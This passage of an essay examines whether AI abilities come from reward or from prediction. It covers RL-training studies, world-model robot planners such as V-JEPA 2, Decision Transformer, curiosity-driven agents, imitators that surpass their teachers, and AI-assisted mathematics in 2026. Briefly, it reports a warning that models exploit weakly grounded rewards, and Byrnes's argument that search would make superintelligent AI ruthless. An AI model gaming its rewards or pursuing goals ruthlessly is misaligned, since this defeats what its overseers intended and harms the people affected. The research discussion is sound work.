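But a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that its chance of success could be as high as about 1.2% per attempt. If the chance is 0.3%, the model has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 54% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without further training. Some apparent gains on "unsolvable" problems are therefore luck, and researchers also need to count the problems that the model solved before training but not after.

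Cai and colleagues report the strongest gains beyond the base model, using RL with a curriculum that moves towards harder problems. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ran three rounds of training with each:

- They gave the model 256 attempts at each training problem, to find those it could barely solve or couldn't solve.
- A teacher model wrote detailed solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the model learned to imitate them.
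- The model then trained with ordinary RLVR on problems that were hard but often still solvable.

Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The five base models left a total of 538 test problems unsolved, and 226 of those became solvable. The new total was 350, so about 38 problems that the base models had solved became unsolved. Luck alone would not explain a fall from 538 to 350.

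Since the model also imitated a teacher, the gain doesn't show what reward could do by itself. The teacher's examples made a few successes possible, and RL could then strengthen them. Ordinary RLVR also had very uneven results. It raised one model's pass@256 by 24.4 points on one test and lowered another model's by 18.2 points on a different test.

The scores before training were also surprisingly low. With 256 attempts, the Qwen3-8B model that Cai and colleagues used solved 23.3% of the 2024 AIME problems and 12.2% of the 2025 ones. Zhang and colleagues' base version of Qwen3-8B solved 68.3% of a set that includes both years. Such a large gap suggests that something about the tests, such as a limit on answer length, lowered the first model's scores. If so, part of the gain from training may have come from learning to finish within the limit.

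For long tasks, it is hard to separate new ability from greater reliability. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter tasks then raises the model's success rate to 90% per step, it will complete the long task in 12% of attempts. It can now do a task it almost never could before, without having learned any new kind of step.

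### Rewards that don't check the answer

Some researchers have trained models with rewards that contain no outside information about which answers are right. Karan and Du mention experiments with random rewards, and Shan Yang cites a finding that spurious rewards can reproduce much of the gain from RL. A random reward favours right and wrong answers equally on average, so some other part of the training, such as the limits on each update, must produce any lasting improvement by bringing out useful habits the model already had.

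Other methods derive a reward from the model's own answers. *SARL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these on Qwen3-4B, which already writes out its reasoning. The model averaged 64.5% on four mathematics tests before the added training. Training with the correct answers raised this to 71.7%. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers gave 71.1%, and rewarding it for being less uncertain gave 71.5%.

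The researchers' own method rewards the shape of the reasoning. A program groups similar steps, such as calculating or checking, and connects two groups when the model moves directly from one to the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L),

where C measures how often a group's neighbours are also connected to each other, and L is the average number of moves between two groups. If the model moves between planning, calculating and checking in every combination, C and L are both 1 and so is the reward. If it only ever goes from planning to calculating to checking, C is 0, L is 4/3 and the reward is about 0.43. This method gave an average score of 72.2%, although the program never looked at whether an answer was right.

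These methods performed too similarly to rank, but all of them did about as well as training with the correct answers. This supports the idea that RL on a model of this kind mostly brings out abilities it already has. Still, a majority vote can carry information about the correct answer. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, the most common answer will usually be right. But if it makes the same mistake most of the time, the vote will reward the mistake. Yang and colleagues warn that rewards backed by less independent evidence are easier for a model to exploit and can drift from what people wanted.

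### Byrnes's count in bits

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses how much each stage of training contributes, using the example of a model asked for a difficult proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after RL from human feedback and 30% after RLVR. He says these numbers are partly made up.

Counting how many times the chance of success doubles gives the size of each improvement in bits. Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, which is about 156 bits, and the two kinds of RL together multiply it by 300, which is about 8 bits. On these numbers, pretraining provides 95% of the total, less than the 99% that Byrnes attributes to imitation. This still fits his view that RL mostly selects among patterns that the model learned from text.

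But bits may be the wrong measure of importance. Someone who knows eight digits of a ten-digit phone number has 80% of the bits but only a 1% chance of guessing the full number. In Byrnes's example, the last 8 bits raise a model's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to almost 1 in 3. For someone who needs a proof and can't check a thousand attempts, those 8 bits largely determine whether the model is useful.

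The percentage also depends on the length of the proof. A chance of 10⁻⁵⁰ is roughly the chance of guessing 11 particular tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 40,000. A difficult proof is usually much longer, so the chance of writing a correct one at random would probably be far below 10⁻⁵⁰, even if many wordings were correct. Pretraining's share would then be close to 100%, however much RL improved the model.

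A bit count is better suited to showing where an answer's content came from. Without pretraining, the model would almost never write a correct proof, so RLVR would have almost nothing to reward. Byrnes's numbers describe that dependence well, but they don't show that a model could do without RLVR.

### Larger models and more reward

Byrnes adds that his rule may stop being true if developers use much more RLVR. Developers rarely publish how they divide their computing power, so outsiders don't reliably know what share of it RL now takes in the largest models. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes writes that RL from human feedback uses vastly less computing power than pretraining, while RLVR uses a more substantial amount. He thinks most of the computing for RLVR goes into generating attempts, with relatively few changes to the model. If he is right, even an equal split of computing power would not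 mean the model had learned equally from prediction and reward.

Most of the controlled experiments use small models. Bangera and Gupta's model has 1 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues' models have 3 to 8 billion, and 18 of Shan Yang's 20 models have at most 7 billion. The training is often modest too. Zhang and colleagues trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and kept the version of their main model from step 460.

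Larger models could benefit more from the same rewards. If a stronger base model solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts instead of 0.1%, the share of useful groups of eight attempts rises from less than 1% to 57%. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more RL would eventually enable a model to solve problems its base model can't, and Shan Yang cites a report that prolonged training does. To test this in the largest models, researchers would need both the base and RL versions, and enough computing power to give each hundreds of attempts at problems neither had seen.

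## Whether a system that only predicts can plan and act

A language model's predictions serve as its actions, but a video model's predictions don't. A video model may correctly forecast that a cup will fall if a robot arm moves left, but the forecast doesn't move the arm or determine whether the fall is good or bad. Silver and colleagues pointed out this gap, and engineers fill it by giving the system a description of the result they want and a way to search for actions whose predicted result comes close to it.

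### Planning towards a photograph

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025) describes a system of this kind, built at Meta using LeCun's JEPA design. Its encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting summaries of hidden parts of each clip. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of video in which people steered a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included the gripper's position, so the predictor could learn what the camera would see after a given movement. Some clips showed failed attempts, but the researchers gave the predictor no labels for the task or whether it succeeded.

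To set the robot a task, a person gives it a photograph of the finished result. The encoder turns the photograph and the camera's current view into lists of numbers. The robot then chooses a movement as follows:

- It samples 800 possible movements at random, and the predictor forecasts the list of numbers that would follow each one.
- It keeps the movements whose forecasts are closest to the goal and samples 800 more around them.
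- After ten rounds it carries out the average of the best movements, takes a new picture and starts again.

The distance to the goal is the sum of the differences between matching numbers in the two lists, ignoring their signs. Suppose each picture gave only three numbers, and the goal was (5, 2, 0). If moving left should lead to (4, 2, 1), the distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If moving right should lead to (1, 3, 1), the distance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the robot moves left. The real lists each have about 360,000 numbers.

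Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that hadn't contributed training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a robot model that learned by imitation, first from over a million recordings and then from the full dataset that V-JEPA 2's clips came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
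| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Carry a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Carry a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a system that never practised any of the tasks, but the samples are small. Picking up and placing a cup includes grasping it, so the higher score for the longer task may be partly luck.

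The researchers also ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, a model that generates whole video frames. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it tried only a tenth as many possible movements. It never picked up and placed an object. This supports LeCun's view that a planner should predict a summary of the next picture instead of its pixels.

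V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before finding one that worked. In one test, the movement the model rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as it should have. Errors like that matter less when the robot takes a new picture after every movement.

### A reward in use but not in training

The distance to the photograph works like a reward with the sign reversed, as LeCun's intrinsic cost does. The robot uses this distance to choose each movement, but calculates it for predicted outcomes before acting.

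However, the networks learned without reward. The predictor's training error depended only on what the camera recorded next, and the same network handles reaching, grasping and carrying. V-JEPA 2 is thus the reverse of DreamerV3, which needs reward to learn but not to play. A person can give V-JEPA 2 a new task by changing the photograph, whereas an actor trained to collect one thing in a game usually needs more training to collect another.

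Nobody labelled the data, but it still depended on the remote operators' goals, which determined the movements the predictor was trained on. If the arm had moved at random for 62 hours, it would seldom have closed its gripper on a cup, so the predictor would have had few chances to learn what grasping looks like.

### Getting round an obstacle

In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2 looked only one movement ahead. That is enough if every step towards the goal makes the camera image look more like the goal photograph. But to pick something up and put it elsewhere, the gripper must first go to the object, which may be in the opposite direction from the goal. The researchers therefore divided the task into stages themselves, by providing two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot worked towards the first for four steps, the second for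 ten and the goal photograph for four.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at Meta and several Canadian institutions, describes a successor that works from the final photograph alone. They trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it in 27%. A model half the size managed 60%, 30% and 21%. The tests differ too much from the earlier ones for a direct comparison, but the low score for picking and placing suggests that the earlier system's extra photographs helped a great deal.

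Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a robot model that learns from demonstrations and takes written instructions. It picked and placed objects successfully in 53% of attempts but never lifted an object when asked to. The researchers suspect that its training data rarely included the word "lift". A planner that works from photographs doesn't have this problem because it needs no word for the task.

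Researchers used a simulated kitchen to study what makes longer plans hard. In one task, an appliance stood between a robot's gripper and its goal. Suppose the gripper is 30 cm from the goal, and the way round starts with a sideways movement that increases the distance to 40 cm. A planner that looks one movement ahead will reject that movement and stay behind the appliance. A planner that imagines the whole route can accept the movement, because it compares only where each route ends.

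Imagining a whole route requires accurate predictions several steps ahead. At first the researchers trained their models to predict two steps from their own earlier predictions, and larger models weren't reliably better at getting round the appliance. When they used ten steps in the last stage of training, larger models did much better, while the small ones still tended to get stuck. Getting round the appliance took roughly ten times as much training computation as moving the arm to a position, and pushing an object towards a target took about a hundred times as much.

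More computation may not be enough to extend this much further. Zholus and colleagues estimate that their largest models are close to the lowest prediction error possible with the present data, and they expect further progress to need more varied recordings. The search also grows quickly with the length of the plan. With ten possible movements at each step, there are ten billion sequences of ten steps. Selective sampling avoids trying them all, but prediction errors still build up with each step. Picking up an object and placing it, a very short task by human standards, is the longest that either Meta team reports on a real robot.

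Part of the difficulty may lie in how the system represents images. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a planner that predicts what will happen to separate objects instead of to small patches of the image. The planner succeeded in 86.1% of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's model. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its score to 58.3%, so better prediction accounts for only part of the gain.

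### Learning how far away a goal is

Another solution is to replace the distance between pictures with an estimate of how hard the goal is to reach. In *Understanding the World Through Action*, Levine (2021) proposed that robots learn this by practising. His imagined robot does what its user asks and, between requests, generates outcomes it might be able to produce and tries to produce them. It could also practise on stored recordings without moving. Levine argues that a system able to bring about any possible outcome must have learned how its actions affect the world. He prefers this to training a world model directly because accurate prediction is only loosely connected to getting something done.

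Later experiments have shown that the idea can work in simulation. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated bodies to reach goals without demonstrations or any outside reward. A critic learns from the agent's own attempts. It is given a situation, an action and several other situations, and has to pick out the one that came later in the same attempt. The others come from different attempts. The recordings of the attempts contain the right answer, so this is self-supervised learning. The actor, which chooses the agent's actions, learns to take those that the critic rates highly for the given goal.

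Ideally, the critic's rating reflects this quantity:

(1 − γ) × (p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …),

where pₜ is the probability of being at the goal after t steps and γ is the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent passes through the goal once. Getting there after five steps gives 0.1 × 0.59, or about 0.059, while getting there after 20 steps gives about 0.012. A goal just behind a wall can therefore score lower than one at the far end of an open corridor, which is what a robot stuck behind an appliance needs to know.

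The critic has to be good enough to learn this. In a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from the goal, a critic with four layers seemed to rate places by their straight-line distance, ignoring the wall. A critic with 64 layers gave high ratings along the route through the maze. Deeper networks also produced new behaviour. On flat ground, a simulated humanoid with a four-layer network threw itself toward its goal, while one with 16 layers walked there. A humanoid with a 256-layer network learned to vault over a wall in its way.

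Wang and colleagues describe their agents as learning without rewards, but their mathematics defines the probability of reaching the goal at the next step as a reward. Levine also grants that a reward for reaching a goal might count as a manually designed objective. In this method, then, distance to the goal is a reward, and the actor learns from it as well as using it. Unlike in ordinary RL, nobody has to design a separate reward for each goal or watch the agent to hand it out, because the agent can work out for itself whether it has reached the goal.

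The method relies on the agent collecting useful experience. A deep network that learned only from the attempts of a shallow one, which explored poorly, did about as badly as the shallow one. Depth also helped little when agents learned from fixed recordings, as V-JEPA 2 does.

Levine points out another limit: some tasks have no single finished state. A photograph of a full cup on a table doesn't show whether the robot spilled coffee on the way, whereas a reward can subtract points for every spill.

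### Asking for a high score

A system could avoid the effort of planning and practice by predicting the right action directly. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used recordings of games and control tasks to train the kind of network used in language models. Before each action, the network's input included the total reward that the player went on to collect. To use the trained network, a person enters a high total, and the network predicts what a player who got that total would do next. On several standard tests, the network matched or beat RL methods that learn from recordings.

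The network is trained only to predict, without a critic, but the data must contain rewards because the network is trained on their totals. A person sets the goal by naming a score. The network then predicts what a player who finished with that score, say 90 points, would have done in the current situation. Unlike a distance, the score isn't used to compare possible actions.

That question can have a misleading answer. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, give an example with a safe choice and two gambles. The safe choice always pays 1. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The other gamble never pays exactly 1, so it can be left aside. Suppose the recordings contain 100 games with the safe choice and 100 with the first gamble. All 100 safe games and about 50 of the gambles ended with a score of 1. A network asked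 for a score of 1 therefore imitates a group in which one player in three gambled. Its average result is

(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

When asked for a payoff of 1, the network loses money on average, even though it could always make a choice that guarantees 1. More recordings won't help, because the proportion of lucky wins stays the same. The network has correctly learned what winners did, but it can't distinguish the lucky ones from the rest.

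Paster and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network can reliably achieve an outcome only if knowing the outcome would not change the forecast of how the world responds to the player's actions. The gamble doesn't meet this condition, because it wins half the time overall but every time in the games that ended with 1. V-JEPA 2 avoids this particular mistake because it predicts results from actions and doesn't pick out the recordings that ended well.

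Their remedy is to group games in which the players behaved similarly and label each game with its group's average score. This raised the best average result from about 0 to the maximum of 1 in the gambling task, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. But the average score that follows from a way of behaving is very close to what a critic estimates. Researchers are still developing the method in this direction, and *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) uses a learned value function to guide it.

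### Learning from consequences without a grade

Websites respond to visitors' actions, usually without scoring them. For example, a page shows an error if someone enters a date that has already passed. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used such responses to train language models to shop online, plan trips and use software tools.

The researchers started with recordings of experts doing each task. At every step, the model suggested some actions that the expert hadn't taken, tried them and recorded what happened. The researchers used these records to train the model in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the result of each action, and then learned to imitate the expert. In the second, the model compared the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's and explained why the expert's choice was better. It then learned to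 produce that explanation followed by the expert's action. An explanation might be that a red shirt is the right style but costs more than the customer's limit.

Both methods beat plain imitation on all eight benchmarks with three different models, but the gains varied a lot. Learning to predict results raised one model's success rate on a shopping task from 41.8% to 60.2%. Writing explanations raised another model's success rate on a trip-planning test from 17.2% to 32.2%. On realistic websites, that same model improved only from 4.9% to 8.5%. Seeing the consequences of alternative actions seems to have mattered. When a model wrote explanations for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on the shopping task fell from 47.3% to 25.0%.

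Neither method uses a reward or a distance to a goal. The goal comes from the written task, and the expert's recorded action is treated as the good one. This can mislead the model when its own action would have worked equally well, because it still has to explain why the expert's was better. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing more than a few alternatives helped less and less, partly for this reason. Ordinary RL with a reward for success improved the models further on the three tasks where the researchers tried it. Before the experiment, the models had also been through instruction training, which may have included rewards.

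*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) tests how much a model can gain without the experts. It trains a language model to predict what will happen after an action. The model gets a reward of 1 if its prediction is close enough in meaning to what happens and 0 otherwise, with no information about whether it completed the task. On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, this training raised the success rate from 13.0% to 32.6%. RL with a reward for finishing the chores reached 81.0%, and using both rewards in turn reached 87.9%. On a customer-service benchmark, the success rate was 38.8% with only the prediction reward and 38.0% with only the reward for success.

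In the same experiments, training a model only to predict the exact words of each result, with neither rewards nor experts to learn from, damaged its ability to act, and its success on ALFWorld fell to 2.8%. The researchers also repeated Zhang and colleagues' first method on ALFWorld and got 83.1%, compared with 82.5% for plain imitation, a difference small enough to be chance. The benefit of learning from consequences may therefore depend on details of the training.

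### Paying an agent to be surprised

The reward for good predictions comes from inside the training process, since it depends only on how the model's forecast compares with what it observes. Curiosity instead rewards an agent when its forecast is wrong. The psychologists Robert White and D. E. Berlyne argued in the 1950s and 1960s that novelty and competence drive people, as well as needs such as hunger. RL researchers call rewards for novelty or competence intrinsic.

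*Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* (Santana, Costa and Colombini, 2023) tested a curious agent on 18 Atari games. A world model predicts the next situation, and the agent's reward is the gap between that prediction and what appears. The agent never receives the game's points. It still learned complex behaviour, and in many tests it did better than earlier curious agents. This works partly because games tend to give points for getting somewhere new, so an agent that seeks surprises will often score by accident.

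A curious agent that is rewarded for prediction error can also waste its time. Suppose it can play with a toy or watch static on a television. Its error for the toy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 as it learns, while its error for the static stays at 0.5 because static is unpredictable. From the third turn on, the static gives more reward than the toy. One solution is to reward learning progress, which is the fall in the error. Each turn with the toy then gives a reward of 0.2, and the static gives none. Once the agent has mastered the toy, the toy gives no reward either, so the agent has a reason to look for something else.

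Curiosity is a reward, because the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring more of it. A curious agent can learn without any outside reward, but this is not evidence that intelligence can do without reward altogether. It better supports the view of Silver and colleagues that a simple reward can lead an agent to develop abilities that nobody specified.

### Who chooses the goal

V-JEPA 2 needs a photograph of the result before it can plan. To make one for their robot, Zholus and colleagues had to stage the finished task, running the robot through a programmed movement and placing the object by hand. Assran and colleagues suggest connecting their world model to a language model so that people can describe what they want. That would make goals much easier to set, but a person would still have to set them.

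Wang and colleagues' agents practise reaching goals from a range the researchers chose, and then go to the goals they are given. Levine's robot would invent its own practice goals, but it is a thought experiment. None of these systems has chosen for itself which outcomes are worth a long effort.

Curious agents come closest, because they choose what to investigate and may find things no human demonstrator has shown them. But an agent rewarded only for surprise values outcomes only for what it learns from them. A curious robot might learn how every drawer in a kitchen opens and still have no reason to put the plates away.

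## Whether a learner without reward can go beyond its teachers

A curious agent can discover things that no person has shown it, because it tries things out. An imitator only copies, so it is less clear how it could do better than the people it learned from. Silver and colleagues thought an imitator might be limited to what people already do.

Steven Byrnes gives a more general argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An AI that chose its actions at random would practically never build a successful company or found a new science. If an AI does either, something has to explain how it found the right actions, and Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI has a goal and searches for actions that achieve it, as RL agents and planners do, or it imitates skilled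 people.

Byrnes thinks language models get almost all their competence from imitation, and so can't get far beyond what people have written. He thinks an AI would have to rely on search to do that. Separately, he expects search to make an AI ruthless.

### From observation to action

A base model writes by outputting its predictions of the next word, and Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that nothing in people works like this. Hearing a word teaches a listener what sound to expect, but saying it requires commands to the larynx, and no simple rule converts the expected sound into those commands. People also have to want to imitate. They may take up skateboarding because someone they admire does it, or avoid it because someone they despise does.

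If Byrnes is right, we can't tell from evidence about people whether a machine needs reward to pick up existing skills, because a student needs some motive to copy a mathematician, while a base model does it automatically. But the model can learn this way only when it has examples to copy.

### Imitators that beat every teacher

An imitator can outplay all the people it copies. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the website Lichess. The networks were given the moves and the final result, but no board, rules or reward. One network learned only from players rated up to 1000, and another from players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500.

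They did this only at a very low temperature, where a network picks its most probable move nearly every time. At the ordinary temperature, a perfect imitator plays like a teacher picked at random, so on average it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues prove this when all the teachers face the same positions. At low temperature, the network plays the most common move among its teachers, as if they had voted.

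Suppose 60% of players find the best move in one position, and the rest are split among many bad moves. The network always plays the best move. In a second position, 30% find the best move but 50% fall into the same trap, so the network always falls into it. Over the two positions, the average player is right 45% of the time and the network 50%.

Voting therefore removes the mistakes that differ between players but keeps the ones they share. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in its data. The gains are also modest by the standards of computer chess. The weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish that the researchers used as an opponent was rated about 1550.

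In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways an imitator can beat its teachers. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who wrote about it, and trained a small language model on the experts' writing. Voting worked well here too. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right, because the experts erred independently.

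The second way is to rely on whoever knows the subject. If lawyers write about law more often than other people do, a model can learn mostly correct law even though most people are wrong about it. The third way is to combine facts. If one expert knows which town a company is in, and another knows which river runs through that town, a model may be able to name the river nearest the company even though neither expert could.

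Combining facts comes closest to discovery, since a known method from one field sometimes solves an old problem in another. None of the three ways needs a reward. But a learner can't use voting to find a move that nobody plays, or combine facts to get an observation that nobody has made.

### Starting without human games

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through RL. AlphaZero began with random play, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than AlphaGo. AlphaZero also had a different network and other changes, as Han and colleagues point out, so we can't tell which change made it stronger, even though people often cite the result as proof that human examples hold a learner back.

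They ran a more controlled comparison on a small 9 × 9 board. One agent learned by RL from scratch, and another imitated games by the top 100 human players. Two more imitated the same games and then trained with RL, but were penalized for moving away from what they had imitated. Developers often use such a penalty with language models. The agent that started from scratch won every game against the pure imitator. It won 66% of its games against the agent with a mild penalty (a coefficient of 0.1) and 92% against the one with a strict penalty (0.5).

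The formula for maximising reward with a penalty shows why the coefficient matters. Suppose human players choose a move 1% of the time, but it wins 30 percentage points more often than their usual move. If a win counts as 1, the agent would play the better move only about 2% of the time under the strict penalty and about 17% under the mild one. An agent with no penalty could learn to play it every time.

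Much of the gap between the agents that learned by RL may therefore come from the penalty. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both methods could reach the same best play. They say developers generally can't drop it for language models, because the model would degrade into gibberish that still earned a high reward. The win over the pure imitator shows that RL can find good play without human examples, but not that RL beat the top 100 players, who may have played better than the imitator.

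Han and colleagues also tested a small language model on picking which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. The model initially got 89% of new problems right, and RL alone raised this to 93%. When the model first imitated correct answers and then trained with RL, it got every training problem right but only 80% of the new ones. The examples gave answers without working, so the model learned to answer immediately, and RL then had no written steps to improve. This is a good argument against imitating answers alone, but a weaker one against imitation in general, because examples can include the working.

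Han and colleagues propose reversing the usual order and starting with reward. In what they call reward-based pretraining, a model would first learn by RL on artificial puzzles with so few symbols that random attempts sometimes succeed. It would then carry its reasoning habits over to language. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of computing and that the habits might not carry over.

Their other evidence that reward improves general reasoning is mixed. They gave six language models easy tasks in two obscure programming languages, with the full rules in the prompt. In the language with only eight commands, o1, which OpenAI had trained with extensive RL, printed two-letter words correctly 71% of the time after seeing one example, compared with 2% for GPT-4o. o1 also copied a five-character input correctly 95% of the time, while GPT-4o never did.

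In the other language, Befunge, a program runs along paths across a grid. o1's programs printed words correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o's 72%, and neither model produced a working program for factorials or Fibonacci numbers. If reward had given o1 a general ability to reason in unfamiliar settings, that ability should have helped in Befunge as well. Both models are now long out of date, and they may have differed in more than their RL training.

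### A data centre sealed for a century

Beating one's teachers at chess is a much smaller step than founding a science. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes proposes a test for the larger step, which is to seal a data centre full of geniuses for the equivalent of 100 years with only a virtual world to explore. Human geniuses would develop new sciences and new schools of philosophy in that time. People did something similar over a longer period when they invented science and industry without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes thinks copies of a language model would fail the test.

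One of Byrnes's reasons is that new knowledge has to get into a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can also read new text in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but Byrnes doubts that it could master a whole new field that way. He imagines training a model only on writing from before linear algebra existed, then putting a textbook on the subject in its context window. Almost every sentence would explain one unfamiliar idea in terms of another. The network would have to make sense of all this within a fixed number of layers before producing the next token, then start again from the first layer.

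A commenter replied that the model could write notes to itself. Once it had worked out what a matrix is, it could write the idea in a form that its early layers could process quickly, and build on that. Byrnes answered that the notes would be as unintelligible to the model as the textbook. An experiment could settle the disagreement, but he says nobody has done it.

Byrnes's other reason is that if the models do update their weights, they need a way to choose which new ideas to learn from. He thinks that if they learned from whatever seemed right, errors would build up until the whole system went wrong. They would need some test of which ideas work, and over the centuries that test would shape them more than the human text they started with.

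This is the strongest part of his argument, but the test doesn't have to be a reward. Suppose two theories about the virtual world give different forecasts of tomorrow's tides. The models can wait and keep the theory with the closer forecast, which is ordinary learning by prediction. A commenter on Byrnes's February post made a similar point, that people learn from many observations just because they are surprising, which involves no imitation and little search for a wanted outcome. Prediction is less help in deciding which questions deserve a century of work, because a learner could try to predict the exact position of every pebble on the beach as well as the tides.

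Mathematics has a different test, because a computer can check a proof. Suppose a program discarded a model's failed proofs and the model learned to imitate the rest. The training would contain no explicit reward, but the filtering would serve the same purpose as a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for an incorrect one.

### Inheriting human judgement

Another commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* thought that the sealed models could learn to select ideas by imitating people. People drop ideas that fail, and a good enough imitator would too. If people in the box would invent writing and the models wouldn't, then the models are bad imitations of people, and their failure is no argument against imitation. On this view, the models would search for desired outcomes, but with human scruples.

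Byrnes agrees that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could copy the process of learning as well as its results, but he doubts that a real one can. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes. He doesn't think it would learn how to spend a month making sense of a field that nobody has invented yet.

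The commenter also asked whether people with only an hour's memory could invent things by keeping obsessive notes. Byrnes is sure they couldn't. He imagines a series of people who have never seen linear algebra, each with an hour to work before handing over their notes. However good the notes became, each newcomer would need far more than an hour to understand them, so nobody would have time to add anything.

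Researchers can test on a small scale whether an imitator has learned how to learn. They record an RL agent as it improves at a game, stop the recording well before the agent reaches its best, and train a second network to imitate the recording. The second network should improve beyond the best play in the recording if it has copied the process of learning, but stop at about that level if it has copied only the agent's strategies.

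Byrnes suggested this test while criticising a paper in which an imitator learned a game faster than the RL agent it had copied. He compared the imitator to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a difficult video game enemy, then beats it on their own second try. The viewer has learned how to beat that enemy, which isn't the same as learning how to learn.

A reader of *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* reports a small success on a similar test. He trained a network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between gambles with unknown payoffs, using sequences of 50 choices. The network kept learning correctly up to the 100th choice. The rule needs little more than a record of how often each gamble has been tried and what it paid, which is far less than inventing a science would need. The result does show that imitating a learner is possible in principle, but Byrnes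 hadn't claimed otherwise.

Engineers could also let a model's weights keep changing while it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods for this may be closer than people assume. One of Byrnes's readers mentions a system from Sakana AI in which one network reads a document and immediately produces changes to a language model's weights. Byrnes wouldn't count success with such a system as imitation, because the learning would come from the program that updates the weights. That definition is reasonable, but a program can update weights either to improve predictions or to increase reward.

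### The discoveries of 2026

Language models made discoveries in 2026 that almost nobody had expected so soon. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerned how fast the multicolour Ramsey numbers grow. These numbers measure how large a network must be before every colouring of its links contains a triangle of a single colour. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, wrote that he hadn't necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime.

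The same month, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this minimum to 67.2%. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped prove the whole hypothesis in November, and that a computer has checked the proof.

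These results show that a system that began by copying human text can find things people don't already know, which answers the simplest objection to imitation, but they don't show that it can do so without reward. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) connects the recent mathematical successes with newer models that learned partly by trial and error. OpenAI and Anthropic both used internal models for some of this work, and we would need a detailed account of how those models were trained before crediting either prediction or reward. Even if a model learned only by prediction, checking its proofs adds a form of selection from outside the model.

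People contributed too. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the first strategies, and Anthropic says Claude drew on decades of earlier research. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had shown the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster had announced a related result the day before, and Guillen (2026) points out in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster gave considerable credit to ideas from two earlier mathematicians.

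An imitator that combines what its teachers knew separately would rely on earlier ideas in this way. But human mathematicians also build on each other's work, so we can't tell from this reliance whether a discovery came from imitation or some other process.

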